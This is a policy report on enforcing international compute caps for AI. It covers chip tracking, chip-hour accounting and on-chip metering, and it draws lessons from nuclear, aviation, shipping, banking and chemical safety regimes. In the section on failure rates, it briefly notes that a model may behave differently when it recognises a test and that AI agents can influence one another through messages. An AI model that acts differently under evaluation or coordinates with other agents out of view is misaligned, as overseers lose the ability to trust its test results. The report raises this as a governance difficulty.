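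A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face breach, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach. The bill sets penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but its definitions cover only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began during a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

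Some outside audits will start without any of these bills. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the controls they are supposed to examine. The accord is voluntary, so a company that fails its audit may face no consequence beyond some damage to its reputation.

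### Keeping track of chips

Domestic regulators still rely on developers to report their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the EU, the United States and the UK had an independent technical way to verify the figures. A domestic regulator can at least demand a company's records and punish it for lying. The American and Chinese governments have no such power over each other's developers.

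Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task of verifying a compute limit into three problems. Preventing escape means making sure monitored data centres obey the rules. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means making sure new chips go only to monitored data centres. Detecting hidden capacity means finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

A chip registry would help monitor chip acquisition by recording each AI chip when a factory makes it, then tracking it through testing, packaging and installation in a data centre. This is practical because few companies make the essential parts and equipment. TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at these companies.

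The registry would be harder to complete for chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If these were as fast as H100s, they could together perform 10^27 operations in about 12 days. They would draw about a gigawatt, so they would be hard to hide all in one place.

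Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider this possible immediately if governments allow access. Future chips could report their own location by replying to signals from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Governments might accept this method more readily than foreign inspectors because it reveals only a rough location.

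### Accounting for chip-hours

Once inspectors have located the chips, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest a form of compute accounting. The data centre records every job its chips perform, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for an illegal training run.

How much the operator has to explain depends on the limit. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days, and each chip performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at full speed. The table shows how much unexplained chip time would be enough to reach each limit.

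| Limit (FLOP) | Chip-hours needed | Share of the 90-day total |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2,800 | 0.013 per cent |
| 10^24 | 280,000 | 1.3 per cent |
| 10^25 | 2.8 million | 13 per cent |
| 10^27 | 280 million | 1,300 per cent |

The data centre could not break Aguirre's cap of 10^27 in 90 days even if its operator accounted for none of its chip-hours. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24, the operator would have to account for almost 99 per cent of them. Inspectors would also have to add up unexplained chip-hours across sites, because ten such data centres, each with 1 per cent unexplained, would together have enough for seven runs at MIRI's cap.

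An inspector can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used. The inspector starts from one copy, repeats the segment of training that leads to the next and checks that the results match. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has misdescribed 50 of them. Repeating 60 segments chosen at random would give the inspector about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment, using 6 per cent of the original compute. If only ten segments were false, the chance would fall to about 46 per cent.

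The main obstacle is confidentiality, because the inspector needs the developer's code, data and weights. Scher and Thiergart propose inspecting these in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak secrets, but admit that this is "a tall order". Inspectors could avoid some of this work by limiting the connections between small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection could still run a model to answer users' questions, but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

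Inspectors could also use less intrusive measurements, such as power consumption and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance* reports that software has identified AI training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy, but in a cooperative setting. A government determined to cheat would try to defeat each of these checks, so a treaty would need several that do not depend on one another.

### Reporting from the chips themselves

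Chips that measured their own work would reduce the need for inspectors. An H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering. The researcher James Petrie has proposed building up to 10,000 small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit would hold an allowance that runs down as the chip calculates, and the chip would need a new licence when the allowance ran out. The circuits would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor everything that enters or leaves it.

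Estimates of how soon such hardware could be ready differ. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the sealed enclosure in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance* still classed on-chip metering as needing research in April 2026. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. On that schedule, if work started now, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

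*Hardware-Level Governance* argues that the hardware should show evidence of tampering, as the seals used in nuclear inspections do. The hardware does not have to be impossible to break into. A broken seal would give inspectors a reason to visit, though it would not prove that anyone had trained an illegal model.

### Why hidden capacity is the first problem to become unmanageable

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the compute limit falls, detecting hidden capacity is the first sub-problem likely to become intractable. Monitoring and chip tracking deal with chips that inspectors already know about. A lower limit makes this work more expensive because more operators fall under the limit, but each chip is as easy to monitor as before. Undeclared chips become harder to find because smaller sites leave fewer traces.

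However, the eight proposals they reviewed concentrate on preventing escape from monitored sites. This leaves a serious gap, since a country could give inspectors full access to its declared data centres while secretly using others. If chip tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Any hidden stock would then matter less as its chips wore out, though better training methods would get more out of the remaining chips.

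The study gives only a rough guide to where detection fails. Its figure of 10,000 H100s comes from a single analysis of public satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the study leaves out consumer graphics chips, which could make the problem worse. It also does not specify what other countries should do after a violation is detected.

### Checking a safety case

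Compute is easier to verify than safety because both sides can agree in advance on what counts as a violation. If a Chinese company declares that a training run used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, American inspectors can compare this figure with chip records and repeat parts of the run without having to decide whether the model is dangerous. Scher and Thiergart would ideally base international approval on safety cases, but they focus on training compute because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped.

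To check a safety case, inspectors would first need to know that the model they were testing was the one in use. Secure areas on a chip, called trusted execution environments, could help by confirming that both had the same weights and code without revealing them. But better hardware can't fix a poor test, and competent reviewers could still disagree about the results.

Rivals could mistake an honest disagreement for an attempt to hold back a competitor. The evidence is also more sensitive than a compute total, because an inspector might need to see a model's most dangerous abilities and the weaknesses in its safeguards, which a rival government could exploit.

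Approval before release would not be enough, because the safety case might depend on precautions such as monitoring users. Inspectors would have to know about every running copy of the model to confirm that the developer was taking those precautions. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely, though this could not work for an open-weight model.

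### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a new international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or models. The organisation would check whether a country's laws and regulator met agreed standards, much as the United Nations aviation agency audits national safety authorities. Each certified country would then license and inspect its own developers, so foreign inspectors would not need to read every safety case.

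Trade restrictions would enforce the scheme. Certified countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them AI chips. A country might have to apply both restrictions to keep its certificate. A developer would therefore suffer if its government regulated badly, giving it a reason to support better regulation at home.

The restrictions would work best against countries that depend on imported chips or foreign customers. They would be much harder to use against the United States or China, because other countries would have to give up trade with one of the world's two largest economies. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods an uncertified country had made using AI. And because the import ban would treat countries differently, it would probably need an exception from WTO rules, perhaps on grounds of safety or security.

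Certification would still mostly assess process. Auditors could check that a national regulator had enough staff, legal powers and inspection records, but a regulator could pass those checks while carefully applying poor tests. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a separate agreement would have to open military data centres to the same checks on chips and compute.

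## Safety standards in other industries

Nuclear power, aviation, shipping and banking all have international safety standards, which national authorities enforce. International bodies write the standards and, to varying degrees, check on the national authorities, but they cannot fine a company or shut it down. Trager and colleagues drew on aviation and shipping for their plan to certify countries, while Aguirre and Altman used the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.

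| Industry | Who writes the standard | What makes it binding | Who checks | What triggers stricter duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | National law | National regulators; other governments review their reports | Greater radiation hazard |
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA | Treaties | IAEA inspectors | Type and amount of nuclear material |
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A treaty that allows notified differences, then national law | National regulators, which ICAO audits | Aircraft weight and type of flight |
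| Shipping | International Maritime Organization (IMO) and classification societies | Treaties, then national law | The country of registration, classification societies and port inspectors | Ship size, cargo and number of passengers |
| Banking | Basel Committee | National law | National supervisors | The bank's size and importance |

### Nuclear power

The IAEA runs two separate systems. Its safety standards are meant to prevent accidents, while its safeguards are inspections meant to detect whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

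Committees of officials and experts from member states review the IAEA's safety standards, and the agency's board approves the most important ones. Countries may use them in national regulations "at their own discretion", according to the IAEA's *Safe use of nuclear technology*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* explains that Britain, for example, used them as a benchmark when it reviewed its principles for assessing nuclear sites. Under its statute, the agency applies the standards to its own operations and to projects that use its materials or help. It can apply them to other projects only if the countries concerned request it.

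The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994 after the Chernobyl disaster, legally binds its members. Every three years they report on how they are meeting their obligations, and other members question them. The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* (2022) calls this peer review. Responsibility for safety still rests entirely with each country, and the convention covers only civil nuclear power plants on land.

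The IAEA published voluntary standards for transporting radioactive material in 1961. They have become binding because the United Nations agencies for shipping and aviation based their own regulations on them. A standard for counting training compute could spread in the same way if governments wrote it into rules they already enforce, such as those on chip sales.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 locations.

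Nuclear inspectors mainly account for material, and plan their work around a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the official definition, the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". MIRI used similar reasoning to choose its compute cap, but that cap is a gamble that lacks the nuclear figure's basis in well-understood physics.

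Among members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear safeguards are weakest in the five nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China. These states accept inspections under voluntary agreements, which cover only selected facilities and let the state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards. An AI agency with the same rules would have the least power to inspect the two countries that train most frontier models.

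Nuclear inspectors also face a problem similar to that of hidden data centres, since states may have material they have not declared. In 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, but in another 92 its conclusion covered only material the government had declared. A 2026 European Union statement to the agency's board still put the first figure at 75.

Even a binding treaty cannot guarantee inspectors access. The IAEA lost access to Iran's main nuclear sites after Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. A year later, the IAEA (2026) said it had lost track of material that included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. At 60 per cent enrichment, that is more than ten significant quantities. The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, but in November inspectors still had access only to the Bushehr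 power plant, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

A similar gap in inspections could be worse for AI. In 17 months without inspectors, a site with 10,000 H100s running at full speed could perform about 4.5 × 10^26 operations, or 450 times MIRI's cap. Returning inspectors can weigh any uranium they find, but the AI site's operators could already have copied a finished model to other countries.

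Scher and colleagues use the nuclear industry mainly to show how little risk society accepts. They argue that many experts consider 10 per cent a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, and that governments impose strict precautions against nuclear risks hundreds of times less likely than that. The comparison supports strong action more than it supports copying nuclear safety standards. Engineers know how a reactor can fail and how to cool it, whereas Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to align advanced AI.

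### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, most of them in the 19 annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention. According to ICAO, a new one typically takes about two years to adopt. At least two-thirds of ICAO's governing council must support it. Member states then have three months to object, and it takes effect unless a majority of them do. According to an ICAO presentation, it starts to apply about eight months after the council's vote. Because states consent by not objecting, a new standard doesn't have to wait for every parliament to ratify it.

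A country can still depart from a standard, but Article 38 of the convention requires it to notify ICAO immediately. Countries must also list significant differences from the standards in their official guides for pilots and airlines. ICAO makes operators responsible for knowing those differences.

ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, a 2013 paper, calls the state of notification "far from satisfactory". Most countries that failed to notify ICAO of differences had no effective procedure for identifying them. In some cases, ICAO took an average of 22 months to publish the differences it received, which discouraged countries from sending them. It has since built an electronic system. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer would need only about an eighth as much compute for the same capability after 22 months,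 so an AI version of the notification system would have to publish differences much faster.

The same paper found that countries struggled to interpret performance-based standards, which set a result without prescribing how to achieve it. A country cannot report a difference if it is unsure what the standard requires. Notified differences are therefore better suited to compute counting, where a government can easily tell whether its count includes synthetic data, than to a requirement such as adequate control of a model.

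The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. It checks whether they have suitable laws, qualified staff and a working system of inspections. At the end of 2024, countries had effectively implemented an average of 68 per cent of what the audits examine, according to ICAO (2025). The average for accident investigation was 56 per cent. Nine significant safety concerns remained unresolved in six countries, including Russia.

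ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other countries can act on its findings. After its auditors raised a concern about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Such decisions give a government a commercial reason to improve its aviation regulator.

Countries can also delay audits. From 2022 to 2024, they asked to postpone about 30 per cent of ICAO's security audits, which are separate from its safety audits, and often asked very late. An AI regime could hardly allow this, because a three-month postponement is long enough for a training run. But it could learn from how ICAO staffs its safety audits. The United States and China both lend ICAO experts on long secondments, so American and Chinese officials already work together to check other governments.

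This record offers some support to Trager and colleagues, who want AI certification to work through national regulators. But Scher and colleagues would consider an average of 68 per cent a failure. They want a halt that covers every country, because development would otherwise continue wherever it was still allowed. Poor oversight of a small airline mostly endangers its own passengers, but one badly supervised data centre could defeat the purpose of a compute cap.

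### Shipping

Governments negotiate shipping treaties at the International Maritime Organization, another United Nations agency. The main safety treaty, SOLAS, dates from 1914, two years after the Titanic sank. Changes to its technical rules take effect on a set date unless more than a third of its members, or members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. An AI treaty could count compute instead of tonnage, but this would probably give the United States a veto.

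SOLAS generally applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, and to ships with more than 12 passengers. A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, must make sure that the ship complies. Most flag states delegate much of the inspection to classification societies such as Lloyd's Register and DNV. These private organisations also write detailed rules for hulls and machinery, and SOLAS requires ships to follow the rules of a recognised society.

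A shipowner chooses the country where the ship is registered and usually the classification society that inspects it, and pays both. The tanker Erika was registered in Malta and had valid certificates from the Italian society RINA when it broke apart off Brittany in 1999. French courts later held RINA partly responsible for the oil spill. AI auditors would have the same conflict of interest if developers could choose among them. Making auditors liable for negligent certification would give them a reason to be careful.

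Port inspections make up for some of the weaknesses of flag states. Officials can board a foreign ship, check its certificates and condition, and detain it until the owner repairs dangerous defects. They apply the standards even to ships from countries that have not joined the treaty, so an owner gains little by registering a ship in such a country. Groups of neighbouring countries share inspection results and inspect ships with poor records more often.

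An AI regime could copy this by refusing a foreign model access to cloud companies and customers until it met the standards. Such a ban would be harder to enforce than detaining a ship, because cargo has to pass through a port, while people can use a model over the internet from a data centre abroad, or download an open-weight model once and keep it.

### Banking

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States and China. It sets minimum standards for banks, including standards for capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses. Under the committee's charter, its decisions have no legal force. Members promise to put the standards into national law, and national supervisors then enforce them.

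The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision reviews whether its members' rules match its standards and publishes the results. In 2014 it rated the EU's capital rules materially non-compliant, the second-lowest of four grades, and gave US rules a higher grade. It could not force the EU to change its rules. Members also adopt standards late. The last Basel III standards were due in January 2023, and the EU, Britain and the United States all missed that date.

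OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for standards on AI self-improvement is close to this model, because each government would decide whether to make them law. Bengio objected that Hassabis's plan needed a precise timetable for becoming mandatory, and the same objection applies to OpenAI's proposal. A late AI standard may take effect too late to cover the models that governments wrote it for, whereas a late capital rule leaves banks somewhat weaker for a few years.

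### Extra capital for the most important banks

Basel standards require global systemically important banks, whose failure could spread through the world's financial system, to hold extra capital based on a calculated score. The score gives equal weight to five categories: size, links to other banks, difficulty of replacing the bank's services, complexity and cross-border activity. In each category, it measures the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks.

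A bank goes on the list if it scores 130 or more. A bank with 1.3 per cent of the total in every category would score 130. The surcharge ranges from 1 to 3.5 per cent of the bank's risk-weighted assets. A bank with a score of 250 has to hold an extra 1.5 per cent, or $15 billion if its risk-weighted assets are $1 trillion. Supervisors can also use their judgement to add a bank that scores below 130.

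An AI score could similarly combine training compute with the number of users, the number of agents running at once and access to critical systems. This would address Sara Hooker's complaint that hard-coded compute thresholds are shortsighted. But the score would be harder to calculate before training, since a developer cannot yet know how many people will use the model.

The Basel score measures each bank's share of the total, so it stays the same if every bank doubles in size. A score based on each developer's share of the world's AI compute would likewise adjust to the industry's growth without being revised. But it would measure only developers' relative size, so the scores would stay the same even if every model became ten times more dangerous.

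Some banks lower their scores by shrinking their balance sheets just before the end of the year, when supervisors measure them. In 2024 the committee proposed using averages over the year instead. AI developers could similarly evade a limit on running speed by pausing some of their agents on the day of an inspection.

### Chlorine under the Seveso directive

The EU regulates sites that store dangerous chemicals under *Directive 2012/18/EU*, known as Seveso III after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. A site belongs to the lower tier, the upper tier or neither, depending on how much of each substance it holds. For chlorine, the lower tier starts at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25.

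| Chlorine on site | Tier | What the operator must do | Longest usual gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tonnes | None | Nothing under the directive | No visits required |
| 12 tonnes | Lower | Notify the authority; write and follow an accident prevention policy | Three years |
| 30 tonnes | Upper | The same, plus a safety report, an emergency plan and information for neighbours | One year |

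A safety report resembles the safety case that Aguirre wants for AI. In it, the operator identifies how a major accident could happen and shows that it has taken the necessary measures. For a new site, the operator submits the report before construction or operation starts, and the authority examines it. The operator reviews the report at least every five years, after a major accident, and when new knowledge justifies it. The operator must also be ready to prove at any time that it has taken all necessary measures. Miotti and Wasil want the same burden of proof for AI developers.

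The Seveso directive has no equivalent of a compute cap. A site with 1,000 tonnes of chlorine may operate if its precautions are good enough, but the authority must close a site with only 12 tonnes if its precautions are seriously deficient. The directive is therefore a precedent only for the regulated range below the cap. Its quantity thresholds also resemble Heim and Koessler's use of compute as an initial filter.

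If a site holds several substances, its operator works out the amount of each as a fraction of its threshold and adds the fractions together. For example, 6 tonnes of chlorine is 0.6 of its lower-tier threshold of 10 tonnes, and 10 tonnes of bromine is 0.5 of its threshold of 20 tonnes. The total is 1.1, so the site is in the lower tier even though neither substance would put it there alone. An AI standard could treat training and running compute the same way. A model at 60 per cent of the training threshold and 50 per cent of the running-speed threshold would then have to meet the standards.

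The thresholds also depend on what a substance can do. The lower tier for ammonium nitrate starts at 10 to 5,000 tonnes, depending on its composition and how readily it explodes. This suggests separate compute thresholds for different kinds of AI. A drug-discovery tool like MegaSyn might need a much lower threshold than a language model, and a weather-forecasting model a much higher one. Someone would have to decide which category each model belonged to, and a general-purpose model could fit several.

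### Permitted failure rates

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe, such as one that closes a valve when tank pressure gets too high. National committees vote on it through the International Electrotechnical Commission. It is voluntary, but regulators and customers often require it, and other industries have adapted it for their own equipment. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a permitted range of failure rates.

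| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Engineers work out the required level from the risk. Suppose a chlorine tank would reach a dangerous pressure once every ten years, and the regulator accepts a release no more than once every 5,000 years. The shut-off system may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which corresponds to SIL 2. The assessor must also be more independent at higher levels. At SIL 1 the assessor can be another person in the same department, but at SIL 4 it must be a separate organisation.

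Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a valve or sensor from records of many similar parts. Software does not wear out, but a programming mistake causes a failure every time the same conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for designing and testing software, rather than requiring a measured failure rate. These methods become stricter at each higher safety integrity level (SIL). The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

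Aguirre's limit on the risk of major harm requires more of AI developers than IEC 61508 requires for ordinary software, which engineers understand far better. His supporters can reply that AI could do much more damage than a faulty valve controller. But a regulator that required a figure for this risk today would get estimates based largely on expert judgement.

### Why compute is unlike chlorine

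A tonne of chlorine is as poisonous as it was 30 years ago, and Seveso III kept the 10 and 25 tonne limits of its predecessor, the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996). If training methods improved threefold a year over the 16 years between the two directives, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 43-million-fold. Governments had the same problem with export controls on computers, which they had to relax repeatedly as ordinary machines got faster. With an AI threshold, the danger from a fixed amount of compute also rises over time.

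Storing chlorine at distant sites also makes it safer. Two sites 100 kilometres apart with 6 tonnes each are both below the threshold, which is reasonable because a leak at one cannot add to a leak at the other. The directive has a separate rule for neighbouring sites where one accident could set off another. But splitting a training run between two distant data centres produces the same model as training it in one place, so an AI standard has to count compute by model or project.

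IEC 61508's failure calculations depend on how independent the failures are. If a valve fails once in 100 uses, two valves in a row that fail independently should both fail once in 10,000 uses. If 5 per cent of each valve's failures come from a shared cause, such as a bad batch of seals, both will fail about six times in 10,000 uses. The standard therefore requires engineers to allow for shared causes.

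Two copies of an AI model have identical weights, so an input that misleads one will often mislead the other. If the copies shared half their failures, using one to check the other would only cut the failure rate from one in 100 to one in 200. Using a different company's model as the checker should help, but companies train their models on much of the same data and on one another's outputs. Unlike valves, agents can also influence each other, as OpenAI's could when they exchanged messages.

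Counting AI failures is harder too. Airlines know how many flights they operate, and a crash is hard to miss. An AI company can count its chatbot's conversations, but it doesn't know how many people used the answers to cause harm. California and the EU disagree on whether the theft of a model's weights is an incident in itself. Without a common definition, an industry-wide failure rate would mostly reflect how hard companies look for problems.

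Even an accurate count of a model's failures would soon be out of date. Demonstrating a rate below 10^-8 failures an hour with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 million hours (34,000 years) of operation without a failure. Engineers could collect those hours in under four years by running 10,000 identical devices. Developers could also run 10,000 copies of a model, but they usually replace the model within months, and the new one may fail in different ways. Unlike a pressure valve, a model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

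Regulators in older industries learned much of what they know from disasters. The sinking of the Titanic led to the maritime safety convention SOLAS, Chernobyl led to the main nuclear safety treaties, and the failure of the German bank Herstatt in 1974 led to the Basel Committee. Scher and colleagues reject learning from disasters for superintelligence because people might not survive the first serious failure. Their objection is weaker for less capable models, since governments could still investigate those models' failures and use the findings to improve the standards.

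The older standards also largely leave out the armed forces. Seveso III exempts military sites, SOLAS exempts warships, and ICAO's convention covers only civil aircraft. These gaps are tolerable because a navy's poor maintenance does little to endanger merchant ships. A compute cap with a military exemption would fail in its main purpose, since a superintelligent system built by an army would be at least as dangerous as one built by a company.

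### What an AI regime could copy

Tiers transfer well to AI because they do not require the regulator to know exactly where danger begins. If a chemical threshold is slightly too low, a few extra companies have to notify the authority and write a policy. An AI regime could use compute to assign models to tiers, with different thresholds for different kinds of model and a rule for adding up fractions of those thresholds. Under Seveso III, the European Commission can propose removing a substance from the list if it cannot in practice cause a major accident. An AI regime could similarly exempt a type of model that proved harmless.

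Letting countries notify differences from the standard would suit the threshold better than the cap. For example, one country might count the compute used to train a teacher model while another did not. If both declared their rules, a developer could calculate its total under each, and inspectors would not mistake the discrepancy for cheating. But countries could not be allowed to notify a higher cap, because their rivals would then have little reason to keep to theirs. ICAO's experience also suggests that the notice should be a short standard form with a strict deadline. Governments could publish differences in how they count compute but share differences in security rules confidentially, to avoid revealing weaknesses to thieves.

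Audits of national regulators would also work for AI, as Trager and colleagues propose. Besides checking a regulator's staff and legal powers, the auditors could ask it to repeat part of a past assessment, which would tell them more than reviewing paperwork.

These audits would not be enough to enforce the cap. Aviation authorities generally want their own airlines to be safe, but a government might secretly want its own developers to exceed the limit. An AI regime therefore needs something closer to nuclear safeguards, with foreign inspectors who count chips and chip-hours themselves. Unlike nuclear safeguards, these inspections would have to apply to the most powerful countries first.

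## Revising the threshold and the cap as AI changes

A fixed compute cap permits more capable systems every year, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Governments could lower the cap, but each cut would bring smaller developers under the rules and make violations harder to detect. Several recent proposals would therefore limit something other than training compute.

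### How fast the cap would have to fall

Suppose methods improve by a factor g each year, so that the compute needed for a given capability falls g-fold. To hold the permitted capability constant, governments would have to divide the cap by g every year:

cap after t years = original cap ÷ g^t

Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is 100 times his threshold of 10^25. If the cap had to fall by a factor of g each year, it would reach 10^25 after ln 100 ÷ ln g years, which is about 4.2 years if g is 3 and 5 years if g is 2.5. If the threshold were still 10^25 by then, there would be no range left between it and the cap, and every legal model would be exempt from the safety standards. The threshold therefore has to fall along with the cap.

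That reasoning applies to a threshold meant to identify dangerous models, but one meant to identify frontier models has the opposite problem. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, Carnegie Endowment) recalls that critics of California's SB 1047 expected its threshold of 10^26 FLOP to cover far more than frontier models as compute got cheaper. Legislators responded by also requiring that the compute cost at least $100 million. Whoever sets a threshold has to decide which purpose it serves before deciding whether to raise or lower it.

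### Estimates of how fast methods improve

MIRI's threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and newer evidence suggests faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

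The most detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an 11-week investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI helping with the research.

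METR's 1.9 can be converted into a rough estimate of g, though it does not measure g directly. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of methods always adds the same number of points to the index, and that g was 3 before the acceleration. If methods now improve 1.9 times as fast on this scale, g is 3^1.9, or about 8, and the cap would have to reach the original threshold in 2.2 years. The ends of METR's confidence interval give g values of about 5 and 22, which correspond to 2.8 and 1.5 years. These values of g may be too low, because the 1.9 covers all progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs. If that part did not speed up, methods must have sped up by more than a factor of 1.9.

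The conversion's accuracy depends on its assumptions, and one company's benchmark scores may not reflect how fast dangerous abilities are growing. Still, the conversion suggests that planning around g = 3 would be optimistic.

An agency could estimate g directly by choosing a fixed test score and recording the least compute that any new model needed to reach it. If the figure fell from 2 × 10^25 FLOP one year to 5 × 10^24 the next, g would be 4. The result would depend on the counting rule, because a distilled model looks far more efficient if the rule leaves out its teacher's compute. The agency would also need confidential information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. American and Chinese companies would be at least as reluctant to show such evidence to each other's governments.

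### Lower limits are harder to enforce

The table shows Aguirre's limits if governments divided both by three every year. The last column gives the number of H100 chips that could reach the cap in 90 days at full speed.

| Years after the start | Cap (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^25 | 129,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 43,000 |
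| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 14,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4,800 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 530 |

After about 2.3 years, a data centre too small for satellites to detect reliably could break the cap in 90 days. After five years, a training run at the threshold would cost about $29,000 at 2024 prices, down from $7 million at the start. Standards written for a few large companies would then apply to university groups and small start-ups. Newer chips would make both problems worse, because they do the same work in less space and for less money.

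A commenter on MIRI's post about its limits thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many operations in little more than a day. Nobody could enforce a cap that low, so the commenter argued that a plan should not depend on enforcing one.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better algorithms because slowing it would reduce the need to lower the cap. If the restrictions cut g to 1.2, Aguirre's cap would take 25 years to reach the original threshold instead of about four. But research needs far fewer people and chips than a large training run, and the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. MIRI also warns that the restrictions would become harder to verify if many people had AI systems that could do AI research.

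Lowering the cap also affects models that already exist. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year, and the cap then falls to 3.3 × 10^26. If the cap applies to the model's total compute, even a small round of fine-tuning to fix a safety problem would produce a new version far above the limit. A sensible rule would let developers keep using and repairing models that were legal when trained, while limiting how much compute the repairs could use.

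### Who could change the numbers

Aguirre proposes an international agency that could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms. It could also raise the cap if there were evidence, close to mathematical proof, that doing so was safe. In his sketch, the agency would agree the limits with member states, but he gives no timetable or voting rule for revising them.

Scher and colleagues would also allow changes after their agreement takes effect. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification, while an Executive Council would govern the agreement. The council would begin with only the United States and China, partly so that few parties would have to agree to a change. This could make revisions quick when the two governments agree. But if either can veto a change, a government whose companies are ahead could refuse to lower the cap.

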